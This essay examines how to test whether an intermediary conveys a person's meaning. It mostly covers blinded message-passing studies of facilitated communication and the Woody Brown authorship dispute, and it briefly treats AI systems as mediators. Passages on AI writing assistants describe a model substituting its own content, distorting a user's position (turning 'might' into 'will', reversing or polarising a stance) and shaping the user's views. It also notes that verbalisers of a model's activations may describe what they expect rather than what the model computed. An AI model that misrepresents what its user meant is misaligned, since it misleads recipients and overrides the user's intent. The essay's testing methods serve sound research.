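# Testing whether an AI intermediary conveys what a person means

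## Mediated messages and the question of whose meaning they carry

In mediated communication, an intermediary puts a person's message into the words that other people receive. Interpreters, secretaries and ghostwriters have long done this. Newer intermediaries include helpers who hold letter boards for people who cannot speak, devices that turn brain activity into text, and AI systems that draft, rephrase and summarise. Most of these intermediaries can produce fluent language without any help from the person, so fluency does not show whether a message came from that person. Researchers in several fields have built tests that try to determine this.

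The novel *Upward Bound* is a recent case in which apparently nobody tested whether an intermediary conveyed what a person meant. Hogarth, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it in March 2026 as the debut of Woody Brown, a 28-year-old Californian with severe autism who speaks very little. *UCLA’s first minimally speaking graduate* (Castillo, 2026), his university's account, credits Brown as the author and says that he communicates mainly through a letter board, which his mother transcribes. His mother, Mary Brown, holds the board and says the sentences aloud as he taps. In April 2026 Daniel Engber of The Atlantic watched footage of the two on NBC's *Today* show at quarter speed. According to The Irish Times' *In all topics, asking difficult questions is uncomfortable* (2026), Engber found that Brown's finger appeared to tap letters unrelated to what his mother was saying. Brown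 answered, in an email sent through his mother, that such doubts fail to presume intelligence in disabled people. Hogarth declined to say whether it had checked the authorship, and The Irish Times found no sign that anyone had ever independently tested whether Brown can communicate without his mother present.

Brown's teachers had watched him and his mother work for years, and they did not settle the matter either. Before the dispute, the writer Rivka Galchen, who taught Brown at Columbia, told Publishers Weekly's *Spring 2026 Writers to Watch* (2026) that she had no more doubt about him than she would about another student whose boyfriend might be doing the writing. In Engber's report, quoted at length in Singal's *The Woody Brown Saga Required A Number Of Institutional Failures* (2026), she adds that she cannot know which of her students use AI either, and that she has to take authorship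 on faith. Mona Simpson, who taught Brown at UCLA, said she had no doubts, then allowed that his mother might "intuit some of what he's intending". Her remark raises a possibility between honest transcription and invention, in which a mother who knows her son well correctly guesses what he would want to say without his having said it.

### Terms

The principal, here Woody Brown, is the person whose message should come through. The mediator, here Woody's mother, Mary Brown, is the human helper, decoder or AI system that turns the principal's signal into the words others receive. The channel is the whole path between principal and recipient: Woody's finger, the board, Mary's reading of the taps, her voice and the typed page.

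The prior is what the mediator would guess from context or general knowledge, with no signal from the principal. Mary Brown would have a rich prior because, as Publishers Weekly reported, she attended all of her son's classes at Columbia and so heard the same discussions he did. A rich prior is not a fault in a mediator, since good interpreters have one too, but it makes an apt answer weaker evidence that the mediator conveyed the principal's meaning, because the mediator could have produced that answer alone.

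### Facilitated communication and the letter boards

Brown's method descends from facilitated communication (FC), in which a disabled person points to letters or pictures while a helper, the facilitator, typically supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence* (Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues) found no new study in those years that tested who writes the messages. Earlier controlled tests had suggested that the facilitator does. *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi) describes a 1993 experiment in which pairs typed a picture's name correctly only when the facilitator had seen the same picture. In the letter-board variants of FC, the facilitator does not touch the speller but can still move the board, time the prompts and decide which letter a tap meant. One variant is the Rapid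 Prompting Method (RPM), which Soma Mukhopadhyay created more than 30 years ago while teaching her nonspeaking son, according to Oman Observer's *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026). The facilitator holds up a board or tablet and encourages the speller with words or gestures, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. It reports that a competing programme, Spelling to Communicate, also works on motor skills. Supporters say that assisted spelling has improved thousands of lives, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism*. In June 2026 the National Autism Center and May Institute concluded that FC and both variants lack established evidence of reliably producing independent communication, the Association of Health Care Journalists reports.

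### AI systems as mediators

An AI writing assistant often receives a few words of instruction and returns several paragraphs, so it must supply most of the content from its prior. This practice is now routine. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that writing, editing, summarising and translating made up more than 40% of ChatGPT's work-related use between July 2024 and June 2025. A summariser works nearer the recipient and selects which parts of a text to keep. Many messages now pass through both kinds of system. The sender's assistant expands a position into an argument, which the recipient's assistant then reduces to a position without access to the original instruction.

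Speech decoders use machine learning to infer words from brain activity, which electrodes or other sensors record while a person speaks, tries to speak or imagines speaking. They are for people whose language is intact but who have lost control of the muscles of speech, for example after a brain-stem stroke. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, put existing communication aids at under 15 words a minute, against 150 to 200 for fluent speech. One patient with severe vocal paralysis reached 78 words a minute with a decoder and a small fixed vocabulary, and later systems have reached near-perfect accuracy with vocabularies of 125,000 words. These are large gains for users. But because the neural signal is noisy, a decoder can also draw on what it has learned about which words usually follow which, and so produce a well-formed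 sentence from very little neural evidence.

The principal can also be an AI model. While a neural network processes an input, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly, so researchers train or prompt a second language model, a verbaliser, to describe them in words. The verbaliser may have learned from much the same text as the first model, and it can often guess what any model would be likely to compute in a given situation. A plausible description may rest on the activations or on the verbaliser's general knowledge, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone. This problem arises whether or not the first model intends to communicate anything.

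### Two basic checks

The mediator's output should change when only the principal's message changes, and stay the same when only the mediator's knowledge changes.

In a message-passing test with a letter board, an experimenter might show the speller a picture of a key that the facilitator cannot see, and on the next trial a picture of a cup. If the speller is the author, the answers should be "key" and then "cup". In a split-information test, each party sees something different. The experimenter might leave the cup in front of the speller and show the facilitator a hat. The answer should still be "cup", and "hat" would identify the facilitator as the source. Hemsley and colleagues describe shielding each party from what the other has seen as the gold standard in this field, and they consider interviews, testimonials and analyses of the finished texts unsuitable for deciding authorship.

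The same manipulations apply to software. Someone testing a writing assistant can keep the model, settings and earlier conversation fixed and change "accept the offer" to "decline the offer". They can also keep the instruction fixed and change the information the assistant has stored about the user.

The check on the mediator's knowledge should allow the phrasing to change as long as the meaning stays the same, since a better-informed interpreter may choose a better word for the same thought. A mediator with a noisy signal is also right to rely on context, as people do when they catch half a sentence in a loud room. Relying on context becomes a fault when it overrides a clear signal, or when the mediator presents a guess as though the principal had said it.

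Information theory gives the check on the message an exact form. Let M be the principal's message, Y the output and K everything the mediator knows apart from the principal's signal. The quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information between message and output given that knowledge:

I(M;Y|K) = H(M|K) − H(M|Y,K)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(M|K) is the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who knows everything the mediator knows. H(M|Y,K) is the uncertainty that remains after that person also reads the output. The difference between the two is what the output reveals about the message beyond what the mediator could have supplied unaided. If the mediator ignores the principal, the difference is zero, however good the text is. For the other check, I(K;Y|M) measures how much the output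 depends on the mediator's knowledge once the message is fixed.

If the mediator already knows the message, H(M|K) is zero, so I(M;Y|K) must also be zero, even for a principal who spells every letter unaided. Asking a speller questions whose answers the facilitator knows therefore gives no evidence either way. K must also include everything the mediator knows, including shared history, the principal's facial expression, and overheard remarks. Any information the experimenter leaves out of K will look like a signal from the principal in the results.

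### A worked example

Suppose the principal sends one of ten messages each time, and the mediator guesses the right one from context alone 60% of the time. In a test of the full channel, the output matches the message 65% of the time.

The mediator's score of 65% should be compared with the 60% it would score with the principal disconnected, rather than the 10% expected from blind chance, because the mediator does not guess blindly. Suppose it reads the principal's signal perfectly on some share q of occasions and otherwise falls back on its usual guess, which is right 60% of the time. Then q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.65, so q = 0.125, and the mediator reads the signal on only one occasion in eight. Using the 10% baseline would overstate that share as 61%.

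The result is similar when measured in bits. Ten equally likely messages carry 3.32 bits of uncertainty. If the mediator's best guess from context has a 60% chance of being right and the other nine messages share the remaining 40% equally, context has already cut the uncertainty to 2.24 bits. Reading the signal one time in eight removes a further 0.23 bits, about a tenth of what was left.

A gap of five points is also hard to detect. Over 100 trials, random variation alone moves a score like this by about five points either way, so 65% and 60% would be indistinguishable. Even an experimenter who knew the 60% baseline exactly would need about 740 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Usually the experimenter doesn't know the baseline and has to measure it by running the mediator without the principal's signal.

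### Why tracking the message is not enough

A channel for yes-or-no answers could turn every "yes" into "no" and every "no" into "yes". If the mediator has no idea which answer to expect, I(M;Y|K) is one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. The output depends entirely on the principal, but it is always wrong. A recipient who knew about the swap could recover every answer, while one who didn't would be right more often by guessing at random.

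The output has to depend on the principal's message and mean to an ordinary reader what the principal meant. A sound test therefore needs both a match rate and mutual information. A match rate would expose the swap, but it cannot distinguish output that depends on the message from a good guess. Mutual information measures that dependence but does not detect a consistent error.

### Substitution, distortion and shaping

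Channels can fail in three ways. Take a tenant who asks an assistant to tell the landlord that she might move out in June.

Substitution occurs when the mediator's message replaces the principal's. For example, an AI assistant that has seen many letters from tenants to landlords might ignore a tenant's request and write a complaint about repairs. It would write the same letter if the tenant had asked to renew the lease, so a tester can detect substitution by changing the request and checking whether the letter changes. The dispute over facilitated communication (FC) is mostly about substitution.

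Distortion occurs when the message arrives changed. For example, the tenant says she might move out in June, and the assistant writes that she will. A different request would still have produced a different letter, but this letter misstates what she meant. Liu and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a system starts from agreement that the use of AI should be abandoned and ends up expressing disagreement. They also describe polarisation, where "agree" becomes "agree strongly". Polarisation loses information that a consistent reversal preserves, because once mild and strong agreement produce the same output, no reader can tell which was meant. To find distortion, a tester has to compare the meaning of the input with the meaning of the output.

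Shaping occurs when the mediator changes what the principal wants to say. The tenant reads the mediator's crisp, confident notice to quit, likes it, and decides to go. The letter she sends now matches her intention exactly. Both basic checks can miss this because they test only what happens to the message afterwards, not how the principal arrived at it. Detecting shaping requires a record of what the principal thought before the mediator got involved, or a comparison group that wrote without a mediator. Liu and colleagues cite work by Jakesch and others in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the writers' own views.

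One letter can have all three problems at once, and it is not always easy to tell shaping from ordinary good advice. A friend who talks the tenant out of an angry paragraph also shapes her message, and the tenant may be grateful for it.

### When there is no settled message

All of this assumes that M exists before the mediator starts work, but often only part of it does, or none. The tenant may know that June is possible and have no view yet on tone, reasons or whether to mention the deposit. Many people find out what they think by drafting, so they have no finished message to check the output against.

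Experimenters usually avoid this problem by supplying the message themselves, as a picture to name or a position to argue. That makes scoring possible, but it tests only how well the channel carries a message somebody else has fixed, a narrower question than whether a novel or a personal letter expresses its author. Another approach is to score only what the principal had decided (June, and only possibly) and treat the rest as work she delegated.

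Brain decoding also complicates the idea of a message. Sankaran and Chiong distinguish decoders that pick up language the user intends to communicate from decoders that pick up linguistic information the user does not intend to communicate. The second kind could track a person's inner speech accurately and still output something the person never meant as a message.

Endorsement, in which the principal approves the text afterwards, is valuable when the principal can read the draft and object to it independently. It cannot rule out shaping, since a person whose mind the draft has changed will approve the draft. The approval also needs to come through a separate channel from the text. Mary Brown has said that she reads sentences back to her son to confirm them. If his "yes" comes over the same board as the sentences, it needs the same test they did.

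## Blinded message-passing tests of facilitated communication

These tests are modeled on experiments with a horse called Clever Hans. Wilhelm von Osten exhibited the horse in Germany in the early 1900s, and it appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A panel of 13 experts looked for trickery and found none, according to Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst instead varied what the questioner knew.

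Skeptical Inquirer (2013) explains that most of Pfungst's experiments compared trials in which the examiner knew the answer with trials in which he did not. Hans was right 89% of the time when von Osten knew the answer and the horse could see him, and 6% when von Osten did not know it. In one version, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked for the sum. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could have worked out the total. Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) reports that he got three out of 31 right. Hans had been responding to small movements that his questioners did not know they were making.

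Pfungst could test Clever Hans without accusing anyone of cheating or knowing how the answer reached the horse, and the same applies to testing facilitated communication (FC). Emily Willingham, writing in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026), objects that critics who invoke Clever Hans treat nonspeaking autistic people as no more capable of language than horses. But the comparison is between the facilitator and the horse's questioner. It implies nothing about the speller's abilities, and a literate speller can pass a test that Hans could not. Willingham also thinks the critics contradict themselves, since they say both that facilitators cue the speller and that spellers do not touch the letters that facilitators call out. A facilitator could do either, or both at different moments, and the text would reflect her knowledge in each case. Withholding the answer from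 her tests for both.

### Hiding the picture from the facilitator

In 1991 staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, began using FC, and soon used it with 25 autistic people. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues then designed an experiment that they expected to support the method. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a retrospective by critics of FC, describes the setup. The researchers selected 12 participants, nine of whom reportedly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The study's nine facilitators believed firmly in FC and told participants that its purpose was to show others that FC was real.

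The pair sat at a table with a screen that let them see each other but hid each one's picture from the other. The pictures showed familiar everyday objects. Participants had visited the room beforehand, and the sessions were short, with breaks when someone seemed tired or agitated. Wheeler's team used three conditions:

- Only the participant saw a picture, and the facilitator supported the typing as usual.
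- Only the participant saw a picture and typed without physical support, though the facilitator could encourage them aloud.
- Both saw a picture and typed with support. Sometimes the two pictures were the same and sometimes they were different.

Judges unfamiliar with FC scored the answers and found no clear correct label for the participant's own picture in 180 trials. That count must exclude trials in which both people saw the same picture, because pairs did name the picture in those. When the pictures differed, every correct label was for a picture that only the facilitator had seen, according to the summary reprinted in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. The rest of the typing was either unintelligible or real words that fitted neither picture.

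In a 1993 study, Eberlin and colleagues tested whether people needed more time with facilitated communication. They measured 21 autistic people's communication without it, with it, and again after 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported new abilities during the training. But when the facilitators could not see or hear the questions, no participant showed unexpected literacy, either before or after the training.

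Neither experiment rules out that FC works for people the researchers did not choose. Saloviita and colleagues therefore tested all 11 children who used FC in two Finnish schools, the only ones in a city of about 200,000 reported to use it regularly. The children were 7 to 15 years old and had used FC for one to three years. School staff considered six of them intellectually normal or superior, based on their typed messages.

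The researchers tried to make the sessions feel ordinary. The children already knew the school speech therapist, who ran the sessions mostly in her therapy room. The facilitators were the ones the schools considered most successful. The therapist held the papers where the facilitator couldn't see them, or asked her to close her eyes while the child looked, instead of using a screen. The children named objects and pictures, described scenes, copied words they had just read, and wrote their own names.

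When the facilitator knew the answer, the pair got 81 of 100 items right. In another 182 trials the facilitator did not know the answer, and in eight more she knew it, because it was the child's name, but could not see the keyboard. Those 190 trials produced three correct or partly correct answers, none of them strong. One child typed "boy boy yes drives" when the card read "a boy eats". Another typed "end of writing", then typed the right word, "watch", when the therapist asked for more. The third answer, "pocketknife", was correct, but the object had come up earlier in the testing and the same pair had just typed the word, wrongly, for a ball.

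The name-writing trials also showed that some of the typing depended little on the letters. No child could write his or her name while the facilitator's eyes were closed, including a boy who could write his correctly with a pen. The therapist then quietly turned the paper keyboard face down. Two children turned it back over, but the others kept tapping the blank side while facilitators with closed eyes guided their hands.

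The design's weaknesses do not explain the result. A facilitator might have peeked, but that would have raised the score on blinded trials. The main scorers knew which trials were blinded, but a trained scorer who did not know rechecked about a quarter of the answers and gave the same score on 99% of those.

### What a different cue adds

Blinding alone can show that a channel fails, but not why. If a facilitator sees nothing and the output is "hareq", the speller may be illiterate, frightened, or unable to find the word. The facilitator may also have held back because she didn't know what word to expect. Showing her a different cue from the speller's gives her something to contribute, which the experimenter can look for in the output.

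In the Finnish reading test, each child saw a card and the facilitator saw another, and on some trials the two cards carried the same words. The results separate what each person's knowledge contributed:

| Who had seen the word | How often it appeared in the output |
|---|---|
| Child and facilitator | 18 of 28 trials (64%) |
| Facilitator only | 35 of 72 trials (49%) |
| Child only | 2 of 72 trials (3%), counting one partial match |

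The second and third rows describe the same 72 trials. Withholding the word from the child reduced how often it appeared from 64% to 49%, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few trials. Withholding it from the facilitator reduced the rate to 3%. The output depended heavily on what the facilitator (the mediator) knew and hardly at all on the message from the child (the principal).

Saloviita and colleagues also gave facilitators cues that were only loosely related to the child's picture. For a picture of a sleeping rabbit, the facilitator's cue was "sleeps". Four of the eight answers included "sleeps", four included "girl", and one described a girl sleeping in bed at night. None mentioned a rabbit or its cage. The answer "girl sleeps in the bed" looks like a guess based on the facilitator's cue, though it might have passed for a child's vague description of the picture if the facilitator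 had seen nothing.

A fair criticism of this design is that it may put the two people in competition. A facilitator who thinks she knows the answer could override a speller who has something to say, so typing "jewel" instead of "watch" shows who produced that word, but not that the child had no answer. This is also a reason to distrust everyday FC, because facilitators nearly always have some expectation of what comes next in a conversation. If their expectations can override the speller's word in a test, they can do so at home or in class.

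### How little it would take to pass

Suppose an experimenter draws each picture at random from 20, all equally likely as far as the facilitator knows. A pair with no working channel will name the picture correctly one time in 20. The chance of five correct answers in a row is

(1/20)⁵ = 1/3,200,000.

A few minutes of testing could therefore produce very strong evidence. If 1,000 pairs with no working channel each tried once, the chance that any of them would get five right in a row would be about one in 3,200.

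A speller who can produce the word only half the time should still score about five out of ten, while a pair relying on luck would score five or more only about once in 16,000 attempts. The earlier example needed about 740 trials because the mediator could guess right 60% of the time from context. Random pictures lower that baseline to 5%, which makes even an unreliable channel easy to detect.

These odds hold only if nobody who knows the answer can cue the pair and the experimenter counts every attempt. In several of the studies that reported success, someone who knew the answer could have cued the pair.

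### The studies that reported some success

Reviewers of the whole literature have firmly rejected FC. In *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), Ralf Schlosser's team considered only experiments that could identify the author and found "unequivocal evidence for facilitator control". They drew on seven earlier systematic reviews and four further experiments, including the Finnish study. Hemsley and colleagues updated the search to 2018 and found 18 papers: 15 commentaries, 14 of them critical, and three qualitative studies that assumed the users were the authors.

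One of the four experiments did report successes, as did several older ones. The largest of the older studies, published by Donald Cardinal, Darlene Hanson and John Wakeham in 1996, tested 43 students with 31 facilitators in familiar classrooms. While the facilitator was out of the room, a recorder showed the student one of 100 common words on a card, read it aloud and explained it. The facilitator then came in and supported the student's spelling on a laminated board, calling out letters for the recorder to write down. A trial counted as a success only if the spelling was perfect. They ran about 3,800 trials over six weeks. According to Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, they concluded that some users could pass words this way and improved with practice.

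*Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?*, a five-part critique by a former facilitator, identifies two problems with the blinding. The facilitators had access to the list of 100 words, and the recorder, who knew the target, stayed in the room. The critique puts more weight on the list, arguing that any first letter, even an accidental one, improves the facilitator's odds of guessing the word. For example, "key" is the only word on the list that begins with k.

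That argument is not quite right, because if the finger lands on k by accident, the target is still "key" only one time in 100. Knowing the list helps the facilitator only when the first letter carries some information about the target, but then it helps a lot, because the facilitator can complete the word. A student who managed only the first letter would appear to have spelled the whole word. So would a student who couldn't read or write, if the recorder leaned forward slightly when the finger neared the right letter.

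Guessing from the list would yield about 38 correct words in 3,800 trials. A total well above that would mean that information was conveyed, but the design cannot show whether it came from the student or the recorder. The study could have distinguished the two by using a recorder who did not know the word and including some trials in which the facilitator had seen a different word. Cardinal's team left out such trials so that the facilitator would not be "competing" with the user.

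It is hard to judge how far above 38 they got. *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?* points out that the published report gives percentages instead of counts of correct answers, and that Cardinal could not supply the counts when the paper's author asked him in 2025. Cardinal also said he had not meant the 1996 study as a study of authorship, although "authorship" is in its title. The team did publish a breakdown of the errors. According to the same paper, nobody could detect the target word in 71% of wrong answers, and another 13% were correctly spelled words that were not the target. Either a literate helper who didn't know the target or a student who misremembered the card might produce such words.

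Olney's own experiment is more interesting because its results can be checked. Nine FC users played a computer game in which they matched a word to one of four definitions by pressing a single key. To blind the facilitator, Olney turned the monitor away from her. Four of the nine scored above chance on at least one blinded game of ten or more questions. Across all the scored games, including those of two users who did not reach significance, users answered 114 of 259 questions correctly. Random guessing would give about 65 correct answers, and luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

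Either some of these people could read the words or someone was cueing them. Olney could see the screen, the user and the facilitator throughout, so she was in the same position as von Osten when Hans did well. She sat outside the pair's direct line of sight and considered inadvertent cueing unlikely but not impossible. Since each answer took only one keypress, a very small cue would have been enough. Users could stop a game whenever they liked, and games of fewer than ten questions did not count, so the results may have excluded some bad runs.

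Afterwards, the four successful users each answered ten questions without physical support. They got nine of 40 right, where guessing would give ten. This could mean that the earlier answers came from someone else, or that the users needed support to point. One man, Gary, got five out of ten, and his records already described him as able to read, though without comprehension. Another blinded test, with nobody in the room who knew the answers, would have been worth running for someone like him.

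Olney lists other partial successes from the 1990s. One boy answered specific questions about stories he had heard while his facilitator was away, and another user spelled out play activities that the facilitator had not seen. In a study by Sheehan and Matuozzi, facilitators had not previously known 10% of the information that users disclosed. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the information a familiar helper could have guessed. The story test is better evidence, because the experimenter controlled what the facilitator had heard, but these studies are very small. Their results are good reasons to retest these people, but they do not outweigh the failures in experiments where researchers had kept the answers from the facilitators.

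### Anxiety, missing words and hostile examiners

Supporters of FC have long argued that users fail tests because of the testing itself. Douglas Biklen, who brought FC to the United States, suggested with Cardinal that controlled experiments are unnatural and make users anxious. The Finnish sessions were unthreatening, with a familiar therapist, familiar helpers and an agreement to stop at any sign of discomfort. More importantly, the same children in the same kind of session got 81% right when the facilitator knew the answer. General anxiety should have lowered that score too. Anxiety could explain the failures only if it arose just on blinded trials, and neither the researcher nor the facilitators noticed the children behaving differently on those.

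Cardinal's study also counts against this objection. His team ran a message-passing test in ordinary classrooms for six weeks and did not report any distress among users. If users can tolerate thousands of such trials, experimenters could repeat them with better blinding.

Biklen also proposed that users may know what they saw but be unable to produce the exact word on demand. Saloviita and colleagues allowed for this by accepting near misses ("switchblade" for a pocketknife) and by asking for loose descriptions of a scene. The participants did no better with these descriptions than with single words. People in both studies also had no general difficulty producing words. They typed a good deal, and much of it named something the facilitator had seen.

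A related suggestion is that FC users have a movement disorder that stops them pointing at what they mean. When the Finnish researchers asked ten of the children to point at pictures without support, eight got all ten pictures right. When they asked the same children to point at letters and numbers, two children, both of whom could already write single words, got everything right, and the other eight failed every item. On this evidence, the children who could point at pictures but not at letters did not know their letters, rather than having a problem with pointing.

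The two participants who could write did worse with facilitated communication. One girl could correctly spell the name of a pictured item by herself, but typed "kioo kollo" when shown the picture and given support.

### Whether the tests are ethical

Some advocates think nobody should run these tests. Autism Spectrum News' *ASN Summer 2026 Issue* (2026) includes an article titled "Why Message-Passing Tests Are Unethical", and The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* reports that this view is common among spellers' advocates. The complaint is partly justified, because most people never have to prove that their words are their own, and a nonspeaking person who has spent years being underestimated may find the demand insulting.

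But other people act on the messages. Wheeler's team pointed out that typed requests could lead to changes in someone's home, medication or treatment. If the facilitator is the author, those decisions follow the facilitator's wishes while everyone involved believes they are respecting the disabled person's. Leaving the channel untested therefore also puts the disabled person's autonomy at risk, and that person may have no other way to object.

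Consent typed through FC may come from the facilitator, so Wheeler's team asked participants for consent through FC but also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a committee. Testers should also watch for other forms of refusal. Some of the Finnish children resisted facilitation physically, by force or by spitting and kicking, and the researchers stopped when this happened. Staff said that the children sometimes resisted in this way during ordinary school days too.

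The results can also hurt families. Saloviita and colleagues excused one child after the first task because school staff feared how further negative results would affect the mother, who greatly valued the messages. This was humane, and the first task had already given clear evidence of the facilitator's influence.

Some defenders of FC draw on testimony from people who use it. Heyworth, Chan and Lawson (2022), in *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*, try to rehabilitate the method by combining published research with the experiences of autistic adults who use it. Testimony from someone who can now type alone deserves attention, but testimony typed with a facilitator cannot settle who is typing, because the facilitator may have written it. Consent obtained that way has the same problem.

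### The missing tests of letter boards

All the experiments so far concern FC with physical support, so the failures do not automatically carry over to the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, which don't involve touch. The same picture test would work for them, but there are almost no results to report. Schlosser, Hemsley and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid prompting method and autism spectrum disorder*, looked for controlled evidence on rapid prompting and found no study that qualified. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, found 5,856 publications in their search, none of which adequately tested who wrote the messages.

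The large number reflects the breadth of the search more than the amount of research. The team ruled out all but about 25 from their abstracts, as Thinking Person's Guide to Autism notes, and read those in full. An empty review also does not show that the method fails. *Empty Reviews are not Context-Free*, on a website run by critics of FC, acknowledges that the earlier review found an absence of evidence, not evidence against the method.

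Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia whose child uses Spelling to Communicate, thinks the reviewers chose criteria that ensured they would find nothing. They included only experiments that controlled what the speller and the helper each knew, and excluded studies of eye movements, pointing and writing style. Jaswal compares this to reviewing whether infants understand that hidden objects still exist, but counting only recent studies of six-month-olds reaching for them. Such a review might well find no studies, even though decades of research with other methods have answered the question. The reviewers had also stated in their registered plan that they expected to find few studies or none.

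He is right that the review's empty result was predictable and cannot show that the letter boards are useless. But the criterion fits the reviewers' question. They asked who writes the messages, and the most direct way to find out is an experiment that changes what each person knows. The comparison with infants works only if the other methods can also answer that question, and whether eye movements can is in dispute. It is also odd that no adequate test of rapid prompting has been published in more than 30 years of its use. Willingham asks why the critics have not run one themselves. They could, but they would need families and helpers willing to take part.

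In 2018 a journal was about to publish a message-passing study of a mother and her minimally verbal son, but the mother withdrew her consent because she believed that readers would be able to identify her. She had told others in her community that she was taking part, and the study had shrunk from several people to a single case. According to the abstract, which is still online, the researchers ran both blinded and unblinded tests and found no evidence of authentic communication. One unpublished case is weak evidence, but it appears to be the only result of its kind that either side has.

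Schlosser's team recommends that people not use letter boards until authorship studies show that the methods are valid. Because their review found no studies to analyse, they base this recommendation on the boards' similarity to FC and the harm that being wrong could cause.

### Looking for the real communicators

Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), in *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, say they know nonspeaking people who now type independently and credit assisted methods for part of their success. They argue that failed message-passing tests do not show that assisted teaching never leads to independent typing, which can take years. They repeated the point in a reply to critics, *Independent typers exist* (2026). They want other kinds of research instead of more message-passing studies, but think a randomised trial would be premature.

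Their claim is about teaching, and it can be true even if the helper wrote every message typed during the training. A child might learn to spell by having an adult move her hand, much as children learn to hold a pencil. One of the Finnish boys picked up basic reading and writing after about a year of FC, although nobody could say whether FC contributed. But if a person typed independently in 2026, that would not show who wrote their messages in 2020, and parents and schools treat such messages as the speller's own during the training.

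David Amaral, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, Davis, and the editor who invited the commentary, takes a position between the two camps. After meeting letter-board users at a conference, he had the impression that there was little or no manipulation, though he acknowledged that he was no expert and that the impression was anecdotal. He told The Transmitter that some autistic people may benefit, particularly those who go on to spell independently, and that the field should use a variety of methods to identify them. Unlike Jaswal, he considers message passing a reasonable method for this, provided researchers test enough people to see for whom it works.

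The existing experiments give a rough idea of how many FC users would have to be tested to find one who writes their own messages. Wheeler's, Eberlin's and Saloviita's teams tested 44 people between them, and none passed. If one user in 15 wrote their own messages, 44 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. Such users may therefore be rare among the kinds of people these teams tested, but the tests could have missed a minority of a few per cent. The 44 were not a random sample, and none of them used a letter board held by someone else. A capable speller could pass in minutes, so screening several hundred people would be feasible, and everyone who passed would have strong evidence to show doubters.

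Such a screening would need to allow several attempts, on different days and with a helper the speller trusts, and count all of them. A pass would establish that the person can convey a word by that method. Later messages could still come partly from the helper, who can guess ahead or finish a sentence when she knows the context. A failure would apply only to that pair and that method on those occasions, and the person might still communicate through pictures, gestures or a device.

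### False messages and the revival of 2026

Mistaking a helper's words for a disabled person's can do serious harm. Hemsley and colleagues single out false allegations of sexual abuse against families, which the disabled person may never have made. Amy Lutz, a historian at the University of Pennsylvania with a severely autistic son, told KFF Health News that people put through spelling miss out on evidence-based education, and that every interaction turns someone like her son into "a puppet". In Finland, facilitation replaced the words of the two children who could already write with worse ones.

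Test results have not always changed practice. After Saloviita and colleagues reported their results to the schools, the special school stopped using FC, but the mainstream school continued.

More than 20 advocacy groups worldwide now promote the letter-board methods, and more than 100 clinics and schools teach them, according to figures from FC's critics cited in The Transmitter. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several advocates of assisted spelling, two of them nonspeaking, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which advises the government on autism. *Upward Bound* became a New York Times bestseller that spring.

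## Eye movements, writing style and other indirect evidence of authorship

In 1991 Douglas Biklen and his colleagues described 22 people who typed with a facilitator in everyday settings. Parents and teachers had doubts, because the messages were unexpectedly advanced and the users typed only with certain helpers. In response, Biklen's team offered six signs that the users wrote the messages themselves. Saloviita and colleagues list these as typing errors peculiar to the user, phonetic spellings peculiar to the user, unusual phrases, distinctive physical movements, different levels of independence, and information the facilitator was not thought to know.

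Most of these signs could appear even if the facilitator chose every word. Two people moving one finger will often hit the wrong key, and their errors will differ from pair to pair because arms and postures differ. A stray letter can also lead to an odd phrase. If a facilitator expects "I am deeply moved" and the finger lands on m, she can start with "moved" instead. ("Moved deeply I am" is the title of a 2004 paper on the language of FC texts, which opponents of FC list on a page of *misleading articles*.) Saloviita (2018), in *Does Linguistic Analysis Confirm the Validity of Facilitated Communication?*, reviewed studies that relied on such oddities. He found their reasoning circular and thought the unusual way of writing explained the oddities better.

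Distinctive movements show whose arm is moving but not who the author is, because a person still moves in her own way when someone else steers her arm. Different levels of independence don't establish authorship either, since the horse Clever Hans followed cues without anyone touching him.

Typed information that the facilitator did not know would be much better evidence, because it amounts to an informal message-passing test. But outside an experiment, no one usually records what the facilitator had overheard or could guess, or how often the typed information was wrong.

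### How much a sign is worth

Indirect evidence counts only as far as it would look different if the mediator were the author. Probability theory gives this rule an exact form. The odds that the principal wrote a message, after someone observes a sign, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(sign | principal wrote it) / P(sign | mediator wrote it).

Suppose odd spellings appear in 60% of texts that users write themselves and in 50% of texts that facilitators write for them. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so finding odd spellings should move a reader from even odds to about 55% confidence that the user wrote the text. Now suppose the user is shown one of 20 pictures at random, the facilitator doesn't see it, and the typed answer is correct. If a user who is really spelling succeeds half the time, and a guessing facilitator succeeds 5% of the time, the ratio is 10. It would take about 13 independent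 signs with a ratio of 1.2 to match that one answer. Odd spellings, typing errors and strange phrases are not independent if one shaky finger causes all three.

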